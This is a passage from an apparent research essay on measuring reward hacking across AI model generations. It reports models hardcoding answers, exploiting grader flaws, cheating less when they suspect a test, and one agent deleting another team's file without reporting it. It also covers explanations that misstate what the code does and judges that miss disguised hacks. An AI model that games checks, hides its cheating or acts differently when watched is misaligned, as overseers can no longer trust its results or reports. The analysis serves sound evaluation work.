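The win rate is an imperfect measure of ability because it excludes every game in which the model hacked. If a model hacks mainly when it is losing, the games that remain are the easier ones, so the win rate may overstate the ability of models that hack often. The ranking also depends on which exploits are available. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest rate of the five models for exploiting bugs but the second highest for reading the opponent's instructions. A benchmark with only one kind of flaw could make it look unusually honest or unusually dishonest, depending on the flaw.

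On this evidence, how much a model hacks depends more on its training than on its ability, and apparently more than on task difficulty. Even on Thaman's hard tasks, Opus 4.5 hacked only about a tenth as often as o3 did on the standard ones. Difficulty still affects which tasks a given model hacks. Outsiders rarely know which data, graders and penalties a developer used, so "training" here is partly a label for differences between models that ability doesn't explain.

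### From one generation to the next

Gabor and colleagues' May 2026 revision of *EvilGenie* compared ten models in the same simple agent program, from a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. It found no significant overall trend in hacking over time. Hacking did decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, but this may only mean that it moved to harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked unusually often on the sound problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the ambiguous ones.

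One way to check is to divide a model's hacks by the number of problems it didn't solve properly. If a newer model hacks less only because it fails less, this rate should stay about the same. The separate runs with commercial coding agents can illustrate the method:

| Agent | Not properly solved | Hardcoded answers | Hardcoded, as a share of unsolved | Heuristic solutions, as a share of unsolved |
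|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 84 of 145 | 3 | 3.6% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 33 of 145 | 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Claude Code hardcoded answers on three times as many problems as Codex, but that gap nearly disappears when each agent's count is divided by the number of problems it left unsolved. The gap in heuristic solutions remains, so a difference in ability can't easily explain it. Four hardcoded answers are far too few to establish a pattern, but the same calculation for Anthropic's reasoning models would help show whether the decline in their hacking is more than a side effect of solving more problems.

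Anthropic's own tests also found a decline. According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic's hacking classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs on a set of coding tasks prone to hacking, and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On *EvilGenie*, a judge model marked 4.5% of Sonnet 4's runs as hacks and none of Sonnet 4.5's. Because a developer's private test and an outside one agree, the improvement on this kind of task is more likely to be real.

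The improvement didn't carry over to every later test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited bugs in 36% of runs on the text games, and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on most of the security puzzles under the loosest instructions. These results don't show that Anthropic's newer models became worse, because the tests have different exploits from *EvilGenie*. But a rate near zero on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

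METR reported a much lower hacking rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 than for its earlier model o3, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* cites METR's finding that o3 hacked in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's later count of 18 hacks in 789 GPT-5 runs, or 2.3%, across RE-Bench and another set of tasks called HCAST. If HCAST tasks are easier or have fewer exploits, some of the apparent fall comes from the change of tasks. Neither figure separates short tasks from long ones.

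In METR's later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's estimated time horizon was more than 20 times as long when METR counted cheating attempts as successes, so the model probably cheated often on long tasks. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 hacked only 0.7% of *EvilGenie*'s sound problems. These results fit the idea that hacking shifts to longer tasks as models improve, but they are weak evidence because they come from different models and METR's tasks may offer more exploits than programming problems do.

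### The newest models

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests 20 models for reward hacking. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates below for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

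| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. This is a reversal for OpenAI, whose o3 had the second-highest rate of the 13 models in Thaman's benchmark. The two tests are too different to compare their rates directly, but the change in rank shows that a developer's models don't have to hack more than their rivals as they become more capable. This change is among the best evidence for the prediction that hacking will fall.

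However, Gray Swan says the test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In the invented example, these correspond to the original 1–16 hour set. Hacking fell on that set even though the newer model used exploits on a larger share of the tasks beyond its switching point. The tracker could therefore show low hacking rates for the strongest models whether or not they hack at the edge of their ability.

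The test also covers more than reward hacking in the narrow sense. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This harmful shortcut could come from carelessness as easily as from an attempt to satisfy a grader.

Averages can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, the same as Astra. Whether Astra's few hacks occurred in the hardest scenarios matters more for the cost argument than the average does.

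A smaller test of Claude Fable 5.2 gave a more mixed result. In November 2026, peralice ran the model on an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with planted exploits (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments, and its rate in most of the others was around zero.

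These two Claude models have the same rate on Gray Swan's test, so Fable 5.2's threefold advantage may be specific to the honeypots. As a check, peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary benchmark task with known flaws in its grader. The task was to speed up a graph-matching program, and a higher target score than usual made honest success harder. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and tailored its changes to the test data. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, but uses recognisable planted exploits much less often.

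Hack rates on planted flaws may not show how hacking is changing overall. Researchers plant flaws because they can reliably detect when a model exploits them. If newer models learn to recognise planted flaws as traps, hack rates on these benchmarks will fall even if the models keep exploiting flaws that developers leave by accident.

### Models that recognise a test

peralice also tried adding one line to the instructions in an environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated. The line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

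peralice thinks Fable 5.2 may be the first model to cheat less when told about a test. Kimi K3 responded similarly to a surveillance warning, though. Both messages could work by raising the expected penalty, since a model may assume that someone who measures its behaviour will object to cheating. The line could also make the evaluator's wishes clearer. The experiment covers only one environment, so it doesn't show how Fable 5.2 responds in general.

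A model that can recognise a test doesn't need to be told about it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what Anthropic has published about this ability in Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic used tools that interpret a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model treated a situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. It found strong signs of this in 43% of audit runs for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

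These figures don't reveal whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, which is cheema's main complaint. peralice's result allows a rough guess. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% of the time when it does. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, its measured rate is

0.57 × 34% + 0.43 × 7% ≈ 22%.

That is about a third below its rate in runs where it suspects nothing. Suspicion at this level wouldn't by itself produce a threefold gap like the one between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. But honeypots may be much easier to recognise than Anthropic's audits. If the model suspected a test in 90% of runs, its measured rate would be just under 10%, even though it would still cheat in 34% of the runs where it suspected nothing.

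The guess is weakened by the possibility that Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line, in which case its hack rate when it suspects nothing is higher than 34%. A better experiment would vary how realistic a task looks while keeping its difficulty and exploits the same. If a newer model's hack rate fell only on the tasks that looked artificial, the drop would mostly come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

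### Hacks that detectors miss

Measured hack rates also depend on how hard evaluators look. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of the passes on their security puzzles when the instructions didn't mention cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier, a NIST audit of Cybench, a set of security tasks, found cheating in only 0.3% of logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs.

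These figures are not directly comparable, so the enormous rise they suggest when put in order may not be real. NIST counted cheating as a share of all logs, including failed runs, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted it as a share of passes. The audits also covered different models and used different detection methods. NIST warns against treating its figures as absolute rates, because they include only what its tool detected in data that other projects had collected.

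The measured rate of hacking can rise because detection improves or fall because hacks become subtler, even if the true rate stays the same. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 missed about a sixth of the hacks as a judge, and METR measured the same miss rate in its own work. If a model hacks in 12% of runs and a judge catches five-sixths of the hacks, the measured rate is 10%. If the next model hacks just as often but disguises its hacks well enough that the judge catches only half, the measured rate falls to 6%.

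With Fable 5.2, peralice nearly made a mistake of this kind. When a grader marked some of the model's runs as cheating, peralice at first took the results for false alarms because the model's explanation of its solutions sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the explanation differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference affected what the solutions did.

AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. They often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning either. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with manual review, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Thaman also treats counts from fixed rules as lower bounds, because the rules may not detect new exploits by future models.

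Running one detector over saved runs from both old and new models would remove the effect of changing detection methods, but the detector could still miss subtler hacks. To catch those, evaluators need tasks where they can check the work independently of the model's account. Such checks are hardest to arrange for long, difficult tasks, where the cost argument predicts the most hacking.
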